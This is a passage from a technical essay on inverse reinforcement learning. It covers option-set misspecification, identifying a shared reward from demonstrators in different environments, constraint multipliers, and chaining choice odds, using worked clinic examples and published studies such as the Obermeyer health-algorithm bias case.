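For people who lack good options, the advice to assume a larger set is unproven and can introduce errors. The theorem requires the person to choose the same thing from either set, but someone without a car would choose N from their own set and usually F from a car owner's. Assuming a larger set also can't turn their case into A2, because they still don't have F. Adding the healer would help by moving a B3 error to B2, but adding F is itself the error. If the learner starts with the correct set for a person without a car, which contains only N, adding F as a precaution turns a harmless record into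 evidence against F. The learner would then treat each further good clinic it adds as another option the person rejected.

A learner that assumes too small an option set loses information about what people turned down, but it does not mistake a lack of access for dislike as a result. For deprived demonstrators, the learner should therefore include poor options in the set freely, and good ones only with evidence that the person could have taken them.

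### Later tests

Freedman and colleagues presented their study at a 2020 workshop. They acknowledged that random option sets are unrealistic and planned to use sets based on actual human biases in more complex environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that train AI systems on people's judgements, still cited this one study on what happens when a learner is wrong about people's options. Skalse and Abate's later theorems cover every kind of misspecification, but they concern guarantees and do not measure how often errors occur with real data.

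The closest later experiment is in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025), where people operate a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick controls only some of the arm's axes at a time, so the operator must keep switching modes and the arm moves in slow, separate segments. Li and colleagues point out that ordinary IRL would infer a reward that reflects the joystick's limits. Their method ignores the operator's actions and rewards the robot for progress towards the goal, which it estimates from how close each observed state was to the end of a demonstration. On a real arm, the robot finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for one that imitated the operator.

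This works because the operators reached the right goal, but by a slow route. It would also work for a clinic patient who takes three buses to F when a car would take ten minutes. But if a patient never gets to F, their journeys don't show F as a goal, and a method that rewards progress towards the end of each journey would direct them to N by a faster route.

### Health spending as a stand-in for need

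A well-documented case from American health care shows how unequal access can bias a widely used algorithm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the coming year and treated high costs as a sign of great need. It treated the care people received as a measure of the care they needed, much as the pooled estimate treats visits to N as a liking for N, although it did not infer tastes or model choice.

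The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients the algorithm scored at the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions.

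The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Around the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check. The pooled clinic estimate would also pass, since it correctly predicts the district's visits.

All of these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes. Some limit what patients could do, such as poor transport and the demands of jobs and childcare. Others lie in the health system, such as discrimination by doctors and the distrust it creates. The study does not measure how much each contributes, so although it is evidence that spending understated need, it does not isolate the effect of missing options.

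In the study's best-known calculation, Obermeyer and colleagues found that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They reached this figure by swapping healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. No working algorithm did this. When they trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for one that predicted total costs and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic conditions.

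The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, keeping the same patients, predictors and training process. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix thus depended on diagnoses, a measure of need other than spending, and the clinic records contain no equivalent measure.

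On the day the study appeared in *Science*, New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm. They told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The case remains a standard example, and *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the American Academy of Actuaries, uses it to illustrate lost opportunity. The paper describes the algorithm as less accurate for Black patients, which is true of its predictions of who needed care but not of its predictions of cost.

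## Recovering one reward from people in different environments

The pooled estimate ignores differences in people's circumstances, but a learner that knows those differences can use them. One person's behaviour is not enough to separate an action's immediate reward from its effect on the future. Comparing two people who want the same things can separate them if the action has different consequences for each person, because the immediate reward is then the same for both while their prospects differ.

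Cao and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea. If two softmax demonstrators have the same reward but their dynamics or discount factors differ enough, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. Cao and colleagues wanted to forecast behaviour. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when economic policy changes, so a model of the old rules will mispredict the new behaviour.

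According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), recovery fails exactly when the environments are similar enough that one shaping potential in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one. That false reward would fit both people.

### Two policies, one system of equations

Rolland and colleagues converted this condition into a test that a computer can run. They start from Cao and colleagues' formula for a single demonstrator, which gives the reward in terms of person $i$'s policy and one unknown value $v_i(s)$ for each state:

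$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_i(a|s)+v_i(s)-\gamma_i\sum_{s'}T_i(s'|s,a)\,v_i(s').$$

Both people have the same $r$, so the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

$$\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s'|s,a)v_1(s')\Big]-\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T_2(s'|s,a)v_2(s')\Big]=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a|s)}{\pi_1(a|s)}.$$

The right-hand side comes from the records, and the left-hand side is linear in the unknown values. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of person $i$'s transition probabilities under action $a$, and $I$ the identity matrix. Up to a change of sign in the second column of blocks, which makes no difference to the argument, the coefficients are

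$$A=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k}& I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank of $A$ is the number of independent equations. It can never reach $2n$, because adding a constant $c$ to the reward raises $v_i$ by $c/(1-\gamma_i)$ in every state and leaves both policies alone. If the rank is $2n-1$, this constant is the only freedom left, so the equations determine $v_1$, and with it the reward, up to a constant. If the rank is lower, the unknown values can change in some other way that still satisfies every equation. The result is a different reward that produces the same two policies. The reward is therefore recoverable exactly when

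$$\operatorname{rank}A=2n-1.$$

For three demonstrators, the corresponding number is $3n-1$. $A$ doesn't depend on the demonstrators' choices, so an analyst who knows the dynamics and discount factors can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

### Patients who apply to change clinics

Suppose that patients in the district must register with either N or F. Each month a patient can stay or apply to switch to the other clinic. A month registered at F is worth one unit more than a month at N, and filling in the application reduces the reward by one unit. All patients share these tastes, with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, but the district grants all of Ana's applications, half of Ben's and none of Carl's.

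| Patient | Applications granted | Applies when at N | Applies when at F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All | 60% | 8% |
| Ben | Half | 56% | 10% |
| Carl | None | 27% | 27% |

For Ana and Ben, with the states in the order N, F and the rows for "stay" above those for "switch", the matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&0.1&0\\0&0.1&0&0.1\\1&-0.9&0.55&-0.45\\-0.9&1&-0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rank is 3, which is $2\times2-1$, so the learner can recover the reward. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the amounts by which Ana and Ben value being at F above being at N, counting the future. Ana's log-odds of applying at N are 0.423 and Ben's are 0.246. Subtracting the discounted gain that each expects from applying must leave the same immediate cost, so

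$$0.423-0.9D_A=0.246-0.45D_B.$$

The "stay" rows give a second equation. Staying keeps a patient where they are, so its reward is $\log\pi(\text{stay}|s)+0.1\,v(s)$. The reward gap between staying at F and staying at N must be the same for both patients:

$$0.842+0.1D_A=0.723+0.1D_B.$$

The solution is $D_A\approx1.58$ and $D_B\approx2.77$. Substituting $D_A$ back gives a cost of 1 for the form and an advantage of 1 for F, which are the true values.

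If the district granted all of Ben's applications too, he would behave like Ana, and the two equations would imply only that $D_A=D_B$. The rank would fall to 2, and any value of $D_A$ would fit. With $D_A=0$, for example, the learner would infer that patients enjoy filling in the form to leave N (by 0.42 units) and hate filling in the form to leave F. It would then predict that Carl applies in 60% of his months at N, but he actually applies in 27%.

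Ana and Carl together give rank 3 again, and they make the calculation easier. Carl's applications have no effect on his future, so his log-odds of applying, $-1$ at either clinic, equal the immediate reward for filling in the form. Ana's log-odds at N then satisfy $0.423=-1+0.9D_A$, which gives $D_A=1.58$. An action that never works is useful to the learner because it isolates the immediate reward, but only if Carl keeps applying and the records include his failed applications.

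### Differences in patience

Rolland and colleagues' test becomes simpler when two demonstrators share the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors, that is, in how much they care about the future. We choose one action as a baseline, subtract every other action's transition matrix from the baseline's, and stack the differences into a single matrix. The reward is recoverable exactly when this matrix has rank $n-1$.

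In the registration example, this rank must be 1, and it is if applications ever succeed, because staying and switching then lead to different places. With two patients in Carl's position, the rank would be 0 however much their patience differed, because neither could affect the future.

A patient who does not care about the future has log-odds of $-1$ even if every application succeeds, so the learner can use them as it used Carl. A deadline has a similar effect, because someone who is about to leave the district and does not care where they are registered afterwards has no later months at either clinic to consider in their last month. Cao and colleagues prove that one demonstrator with a fixed deadline can be enough if the reward stays the same from month to month, the learner knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions differ enough in the states they lead to.

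Cao and colleagues generated a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions and tried to recover its reward from exact policies. With one policy, at a discount factor of 0.95, six runs from different starting points all reproduced the behaviour closely but got the reward wrong. When they added a second policy, at a discount factor of 0.25, all six runs recovered the reward up to a constant, with errors roughly ten times smaller.

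In that experiment, the learner had the correct discount factors, which nobody records for real people. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive-care teams that differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, which they interpret as a difference in planning horizon. They prove that if the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward fits or a single reward fits but may be false.

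A learner can assume a wrong discount factor and still find a reward that fits. Suppose the demonstrators are Ana and a patient who ignores the future and whose applications always succeed, and the learner assumes that this patient's discount factor is 0.5. One reward, up to a constant, fits both sets of records. Under it, applying to leave N carries a penalty of 2.13 units and applying to leave F brings a small benefit. More demonstrators help, because a wrong set of discount factors then has to fit more policies. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two demonstrators, usually only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

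### Events that nobody controls

Flu comes to the district in winter whatever the patients do. Suppose the learner adds five units to every reward in flu season, for both clinics and both actions. Each patient's expected total reward rises by the same amount whichever action they choose, so no choice changes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its present value. A separate constant remains free for each value of the variable, so the learner cannot recover the reward up to a single constant. This holds for any number of demonstrators, even if the variable behaves differently in each person's environment.

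Weather, customer demand and the stock market are exogenous for most people, so almost any realistic model has this problem. How much it matters depends on the question. The learner cannot determine whether patients are better off in winter or summer, but it may still predict which clinic they choose in each season, because predicting choices doesn't require recovering the full reward.

The learner can narrow the possible rewards by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the quality of a clinic and the length of the journey, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Rolland and colleagues add the $d$ unknown weights to the system of equations. The learner can then recover the reward up to a constant if the enlarged matrix has rank $2n+d-1$. If no weighting of the features produces a constant reward, the required rank is $2n+d$, and a matrix of that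 rank lets the learner recover the reward exactly.

One test used a standard economic model of a firm that decides each period how much to invest. The firm's state combines its capital with a productivity shock that it cannot influence, each with 20 possible levels, which makes 400 states. Investment also has 20 levels. Two firms faced shocks of different volatility. The matrix had rank 552, far below the 799 needed, so the reward was not recoverable. The learner was then told that the reward was a combination of output, capital left after depreciation, and investment. The enlarged matrix had rank 803, which is $2\times400+3$, and the learner recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

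None of the three features depends on the weather or the state of the economy alone, so using them rules out the free constants by assumption. This assumption is reasonable for a firm whose accounts define its profit. To make it for patients, an analyst would have to know in advance everything patients care about in a clinic.

A stricter restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. One demonstrator is then enough, under the same condition as for two people who differ only in patience. The registration example violates this restriction because filling in the form lowers the reward. Ana's records alone would reveal the violation, since her behaviour would imply $D_A=0.47$ at N but $D_A=2.69$ at F.

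### How different the environments must be

Almost any two environments chosen at random pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. They also built a gridworld with 100 cells and four moves, where a random move sometimes replaced the one the demonstrator intended. This happened to one demonstrator 40% of the time and to the other 20%. The two environments passed the rank test, and the learner recovered the reward up to a constant, including a different penalty for each direction of movement. Varying only the discount factor between the demonstrators also worked.

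These experiments check the algebra rather than learning from data, because the algorithm received the exact policies and transition probabilities. With estimates in their place, the rank can mislead, since tiny errors are enough to turn dependent equations into apparently independent ones. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the singular values of the matrix, which measure how strongly the equations respond to changes in the unknowns. One is always zero because of the free constant. The reward is recoverable if the next smallest, $\sigma$, is above zero. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth (in spectral norm), this is certain when the value calculated from the estimates satisfies

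$$\sigma>\epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

The table applies the test to Ana and Ben for different success rates of Ben's applications.

| Ben's applications granted | Rank | $\sigma$ | Largest tolerable error in Ben's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0 | None |
| 90% | 3 | 0.007 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 3 | 0.042 | 1.2 percentage points |
| None | 3 | 0.094 | 2.6 percentage points |

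An analyst would need the outcomes of about 7,000 applications to estimate a success rate of 50% to within 1.2 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a success rate of 90%, the analyst would need about 90,000. The test is cautious, since the rank in this example falls only if Ben's applications always succeed. But passing it does not guarantee a good estimate, because the policies also contain errors. When 90% of Ben's applications succeed, he applies in 59.9% of his months at N and Ana in 60.4% of hers, and the learner has to recover the reward from differences of that size.

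Cao and colleagues warned that stability depends on these singular values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a pair can pass the rank test and still yield a badly wrong reward. Their example has two states, one of which earns a unit of reward. The first demonstrator's actions have no effect on where they go, and the second's have almost none. Both therefore choose nearly at random, and the opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour almost perfectly. The pair still passes the test, because the rank is 3 as long as the second demonstrator has any influence. In a new environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 units of total discounted reward.

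Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose replacing the yes-or-no test with the angle $\theta$ between the shaping changes one environment permits and those the other permits. The rank condition holds whenever $\theta>0$. But the guaranteed bound on loss in a new environment is proportional to $1/\sin^2(\theta/2)$, so for small angles, halving the angle makes the bound about four times larger. The bound is also very loose. For softmax demonstrators with rewards of up to 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it contains a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the worst case.

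### The assumptions and real people

The theorem assumes that the learner knows everyone's dynamics and which person produced which behaviour. It also assumes that people follow the softmax rule, sometimes try every action, and all share one reward. Each assumption is doubtful for real people, and the registration example shows what can happen when the assumptions fail.

People act on what they *believe* will happen, so even perfect records of what did happen would not give the right dynamics. Suppose Ben thinks that half of his applications will succeed, but in fact three quarters do. A learner that takes the true rate from the records and combines his behaviour with Ana's will infer that applying to leave N has a reward of −3.5 and applying to leave F has a reward of +1.5. Budgets cause a different problem, because they add an unknown multiplier to each person's apparent reward, so the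 two people no longer share one apparent reward.

The learner also needs to match each policy to its dynamics. If the records do not show whose applications the district grants, the learner can recover only an average of Ana's, Ben's and Carl's policies, and a single policy leaves one number per state of the reward undetermined. Even when the records name each person, few people face the same decision often enough for an analyst to estimate their individual choice probabilities, so in practice the analyst must group people and assume that everyone in a group faces the same odds.

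Rolland and colleagues concede that humans do not follow the softmax model. Their result also holds for other strictly noisy choice rules if the learner knows the rule, but not for people who always take the best action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the field's standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Even when people do follow the softmax model, the learner has to assume the right noise level. If Carl had $\lambda=2$ and the learner assumed 1, it would put the cost of the form at 0.5 instead of 1. Ana's choices at N would then imply $D_A=1.03$ and her choices at F would imply 2.14, so no reward would fit both. Villin and colleagues also assume a known noise level in their guarantees, and show that a wrong one adds an error proportional to how far it makes the demonstrator fall short of optimal.

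The contradiction in Carl's case is useful because it shows that something is wrong. Large problems offer many such checks. The 100-cell gridworld has 400 equations, of which only 199 can be independent, so the data must satisfy 201 further conditions. But a failed check does not show which assumption is wrong, and some errors pass every check.

A learner can miss a difference in taste and still fit the data. Suppose Ben likes F by two units and Ana by one, and the learner assumes that they agree. It finds a reward that fits both records perfectly. Under this reward, the clinics are equally good, applying to leave N is worth 8 units, and applying to leave F is worth −10 units. Neither patient's true reward resembles this one. The theorem guarantees that only one shared reward can fit, but not that the two people share a reward.

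Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose environment changes over time, instead of two people. For example, the district might start to grant Carl's applications. Observing only Carl makes the assumption of a shared reward easier to defend, as long as his tastes stay the same and he has noticed the change.

### Options with zero probability

The theorem also requires every action to have a probability above zero, and people who lack an option do not meet this condition. For example, Dana is registered at N and lives in an area that F does not serve, so she has no form to fill in. Her probability of switching is zero, and the formula for the reward contains $\log 0$, which is undefined.

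The learner could delete the equations for Dana's switching. This leaves her two "stay" equations, but also two unknown values, one for each state. Whatever reward the learner infers from Ana's behaviour, it can choose Dana's values to match. The combined system has rank 2, and Dana's records add nothing to Ana's. In general, each person adds one unknown for each state and one equation for each option they have in that state. Someone with only one option in every state therefore adds no information about the reward.

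Dana and Carl differ only in that Carl applies and fails. If the district records registrations but not applications, both appear as people who remain at N. The learner might then treat Dana like Carl and replace the zero with a small number, such as one application in 1,000 months. It would infer that the form reduces reward by 6.9 units. Combined with Ana's records, this implies $D_A=8.1$ at N and $D_A=-5.0$ at F, so no reward fits. Rolland and colleagues' algorithm solves the equations by least squares, which returns a compromise even when they conflict.

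The people without cars in the original clinic example are in Dana's position. An analyst could instead treat the missing car as part of the dynamics, so that every attempt to reach F ends at N. The theorem would then apply only if people without cars regularly set out for F and the records showed it. A softmax chooser does set out regularly when an attempt loses little reward. Most real people stop trying once they know they will fail, and their records then become indistinguishable from Dana's. Refused applications and waiting lists are among the few records of failed attempts.

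If nobody can take an option, its reward appears in none of the equations, and more demonstrations from the same environment will never reveal it, as Villin and colleagues note of unreachable states. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) finds more generally that what a learner can identify in an environment depends on the differences between the feasible courses of action there.

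Information about F must therefore come from people who can go there. In the registration example, the learner needs at least two such people whose circumstances differ in some other way, such as Ana and Ben. People without access to F can still help determine the rewards of other clinics if they have more than one to choose from.

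## When differing limits can be separated from shared tastes

The learner could combine Ana's and Ben's records because it had the rate at which the district granted each person's applications. Budgets are harder to separate from shared tastes, because they affect behaviour through multipliers that the records don't list. Missing options are easier to handle, because under the softmax rule, removing an option doesn't change the odds between those that remain.

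### When a limit binds on everyone

Suppose several groups share the reward $r$ and face a limit on the same thing, such as fuel, but at different thresholds. Let $\Psi$ be the column of costs and $\xi_k$ the multiplier of group $k$. By the duality result, the group behaves as if it had no limit and the apparent reward $\hat r_k=r-\Psi\xi_k$. Now add $t\Psi$ to the reward and $t$ to every multiplier:

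$$(r+t\Psi)-\Psi(\xi_k+t)=r-\Psi\xi_k=\hat r_k.$$

The shift leaves every group's apparent reward and behaviour unchanged. The only restriction is that no multiplier may become negative. If the limit binds on every group, all the multipliers are positive, so $t$ can be any positive number and some negative ones. Observing more groups does not help, because the same shift works for all of them. For example, the records from a district whose people badly want to drive to F look the same as those from a district whose people want it only mildly, if fuel money limits both to the same number of trips.

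Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave demonstrators with different constraints to future work, but the shift follows from their result for one demonstrator. The rewards that fit one constrained person form a cone with the apparent reward at its tip. A reward that several groups share must lie in all of their cones. If the groups have the same dynamics and the same single limited quantity, the overlap is also a cone, with the apparent reward of the least constrained group at its tip. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives the same ambiguity as a reason for assuming a known reward. Many combinations of rewards and constraints can generate the same trajectories, so a method that learned both would need a rule for choosing among them.

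In the capped-action example, a second constrained group adds little. The true gap between the actions is 2. One group may take action 2 at most three quarters of the time, and another at most half. Both caps bind, so the learner sees action 2 chosen 75% and 50% of the time and calculates apparent gaps of 1.10 and 0. Every row of the table is consistent with these records.

| True gap | Multiplier under the 3/4 cap | Multiplier under the 1/2 cap | Share of action 2 without a cap |
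|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 4 | 2.90 | 4.00 | 98% |

The group with the looser cap shows that the gap is at least 1.10, so the lower bound of 0 from the group with the tighter cap adds nothing. Together, the two groups reveal the difference between the multipliers, which is 1.10 in every row, but not the value of either one. An uncapped group takes action 1 in 12% of cases and action 2 in 88%, so its log-odds of taking action 2 are 2, and only the middle row fits.

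A binding limit on the *other* action would also help. Suppose a group can take action 1 at most 5% of the time. Its apparent gap is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94, which overstates the taste for action 2. The true gap must then lie between 1.10 and 2.94.

Differences in dynamics do not remove the ambiguity, because the shift does not depend on where actions lead. Suppose Ana and Ben must pay a fee for every application, and neither can afford as many as they would like. The difference between their multipliers is another unknown, which adds a column of fees to their matrix. The rank rises from 3 to 4, which is enough to determine that difference and how much patients prefer F to N. But the learner still cannot distinguish a dislike of the form from a shortage of money for the fee.

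*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning from travel records, notes that an apparent preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare, transport the person cannot use, or activities missing from the data. If everyone in a survey has young children and too little time, comparing the busier parents with the less busy ones will show whose time is scarcer, but not how much any of them would like to go out.

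The algorithm in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) learns both a task reward and a constraint, which seems to contradict this conclusion. It splits the demonstrator's overall reward into a task part and a remainder, which it treats as a penalty with a multiplier. But behaviour depends only on the sum of the two parts, so the split has to come from the structure that the method imposes, such as the assumption that the remainder is the same for every task.

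### Finding the price of a limit

The most direct solution is to use a reference group that the limit does not constrain. Drivers with plenty of money go to F in 73% of months, which gives the true gap of 1. A driver who can pay for fuel in only half of the months has an apparent gap of 0, so that driver's multiplier must be 1. One reference group is enough, but the precision of the estimate then depends on that group alone. With 100 choices by the uncapped group in the two-action example, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 ± 0.6, and a million choices by capped people would not narrow it. The researcher must also know that the group is unconstrained, and a high income does not prove this, since people with more money may be short of time.

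But no group has to be free of every limit. Suppose patients can reach F by car, which uses fuel, or by a slow bus, which takes an afternoon. Retired people on small pensions run out of fuel money but not afternoons, so their odds of taking the bus to F rather than visiting N show how much they like going to F by bus. Busy, well-paid workers run out of afternoons but not fuel money, so their odds of driving to F rather than visiting N show how much they like driving to F. If driving were the only way to reach F and took both fuel and an afternoon, neither group could serve as a reference.

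People who visibly stay below their limit can also serve as a reference, because their multiplier is zero. The driver with fuel money for 80% of months is an example. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses this rule, complementary slackness, as one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for a constrained optimum.

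Separating limits from tastes this way requires a known cap and long records of choices. Under a 75% cap on action 2, a 73% share reveals a person's taste, but a 75% share gives only a lower bound on it. A researcher would need about 2,100 choices to tell these two shares apart with 95% confidence.

Sometimes a researcher knows that one group has more fuel money than another, but not how much either has. If both go to F equally often, the richer group must have money to spare, so its multiplier is zero. If the groups share the same tastes, the poorer group's multiplier is also zero, because its apparent reward is the same. But if the poorer group wanted F more, its budget could be what limits it to the same number of visits.

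Engineers mostly use the KKT conditions in the opposite direction, to infer unknown limits from a known reward. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot with a limit on its joint speeds. The robot broke the limit 15 times on average when the method used the exact reward and 89 times when it used a learned approximation. Training the approximation to match the slopes of the exact reward reduced the average to 67, but that training requires the exact reward.

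*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) fits the reward and the limit together, within families of formulas that the researcher chooses in advance. Its algorithm labels a state safe or unsafe only if the label is the same under every limit that fits the demonstrations, and otherwise returns "unsure". A method for learning tastes could likewise return "at least 1.10" for the capped groups instead of a single number.

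### Features that keep tastes and costs apart

Assumptions about the reward can take the place of a reference group. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\Phi w$, where each column of $\Phi$ gives one feature's value for every state and action. Let $U$ be a matrix whose columns generate all the shaping terms. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for softmax demonstrators, the learner can recover the reward exactly if

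$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\,U,\,\Psi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}[U,\,\Psi].$$

This means that no reward built from the features, other than zero, equals a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs.

Suppose clinics F, M and N are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 and have quality scores of 2, 1 and 0. Only F uses fuel, and everyone is short of it. The condition holds, with ranks of 1 and 2 adding up to 3. M gets 1.65 times as many visits as N, so the learner infers that a point of quality is worth $\log 1.65$, or about 0.5. F scores two points more than N, so the learner correctly infers that F is worth one unit more, without observing anyone who has enough fuel.

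The result depends on accurate scores. If the learner gave F a score of 3, it would infer a gap of 1.5, and it could not detect the mistake from the records because a larger multiplier would account for it. The condition fails if fuel use rises in step with quality, for example if F takes two tanks, M one and N none. It also fails in the two-action example whatever the features are, because a constant and the cost of action 2 can together produce any reward.

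Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the condition in their gridworld of 36 cells. Features for the 20 edge cells satisfied it, but features for all 36 cells did not. When they lifted the limits, constrained inference with the edge features had a loss of zero to within rounding error. With all 36 features, the loss was 0.0017, still small compared with losses of 0.29 and 0.59 for the methods that ignored the limits. Failing the condition therefore need not lead to a large loss, although nothing guarantees a small one. To check the condition, an analyst has to know the dynamics and the constraint costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest that demonstrators with different dynamics and constraints might ease this requirement. By the shift argument, different thresholds for the same limit will not be enough if the limit binds on everyone.

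A reference group cannot rule out potential shaping, though features that pass this test can. In problems like the registration example, the learner therefore also needs demonstrations from someone with different dynamics or a different discount factor, and this person may be constrained. If Ana can afford every fee and Ben cannot, the rank of 4 is enough to recover the whole reward up to a constant. When nobody controls a variable, such as flu season, the reward can still be recovered only up to a separate constant for each of the variable's values, as Rolland and colleagues proved.

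### Chaining tastes across option sets

Under softmax choice, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets a learner that knows each person's option set compare options that no single person ever had together.

Suppose people in the west of the district can reach F and M, people in the east can reach M and N, and nobody can reach both F and N. Westerners go to F 62% of the time, and easterners go to M 62% of the time. Writing $u$ for the value of a clinic, the learner adds the log-odds:

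$$u_F-u_N=\log\frac{0.622}{0.378}+\log\frac{0.622}{0.378}\approx0.5+0.5=1.$$

It can then predict that someone choosing between F and N would go to F 73% of the time, although the records include no one who faced that choice.

To check whether this works for a larger set of options, one can draw a line between two options whenever some group has both. If the lines connect all the options, directly or through others, the learner can recover every gap. If a neighbouring district has its own clinics P and Q and nobody crosses the boundary, the learner can compare P with Q and F with N, but not P with F.

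If nobody has an option, no choice connects it to the others. If the region plans a hospital, H, that nobody can reach yet, the records would be the same whether H is better than F or worse than N.

Visits alone do not show whether an unused option was available. In a test with 20 routes across a grid of 36 cells, the algorithm by Shah and colleagues correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some open ground that no route had crossed. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that constraint learning typically forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. They reduce this problem by using demonstrations of many different tasks, since people with different aims try more of the available options. People who all want the same thing, as in the clinic example, provide less evidence of which options are available.

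Each link in a chain adds sampling error. With 100 visits from each side of the district, a 95% confidence interval for the gap between F and N runs from about 0.43 to 1.57. With 100 visits by people who could reach both clinics, it would run from 0.56 to 1.44. Their choices would also test the chain, because their log-odds should equal the sum of its links. A clear mismatch would mean that the odds are not constant or that the groups have different tastes.

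Budgets and chains can interact. If westerners are short of fuel for trips to F, the link between F and M understates their liking for F, and so does every comparison that uses that link. Where a visit affects later months, the learner has to solve a system of equations like the one for Ana and Ben instead of adding log-odds.

### Near-duplicate options

Real choices often violate constant odds when two options are nearly the same. Suppose a second practice, M2, opens next door to M, and westerners regard the two as interchangeable. They still go to F 62% of the time, but now go to M and M2 19% of the time each. The odds between F and M have doubled from 1.65 to 3.3, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If westerners were softmax choosers, M2 would draw visits from F and M in proportion to their shares, and F's share would fall to 45%.

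A learner that chains the new records overstates the gap between F and N by $\log 2$, or 0.69. It then predicts that people choosing between those two clinics would go to F 84% of the time, when the correct figure is 73%. Treating M and M2 as one option solves the problem here, but the researcher has to recognise the duplicates, and many real options are only partly alike. Someone in a town may have several similar clinics within reach and someone in a village only one, so the error can vary with access and look like a difference in taste.

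### When the people with access want different things

Constant odds can also appear to fail in pooled records even when every individual satisfies them. Tomlinson and Ugander give an example with pets. A quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat a quarter of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog three quarters of the time. Some people can also have a fish, which affects nobody's choice between the other two. A quarter of cat people and three quarters of dog people have this option, so dogs make up 50% of choices without a fish on offer and 70% with one. A learner might conclude that fish make dogs more appealing. If everyone had the same options, the share of dogs would be 62.5% with or without the fish.

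Tomlinson and Ugander prove that records from different option sets give the right average if people's options are unrelated to their tastes, or if everyone has the same tastes. If neither is true, a population of softmax choosers can produce any pattern of choices. So when the odds differ between groups and the records contain nothing else about the people, the learner cannot tell whether the options influence one another or whether people's tastes are related to the options they have.

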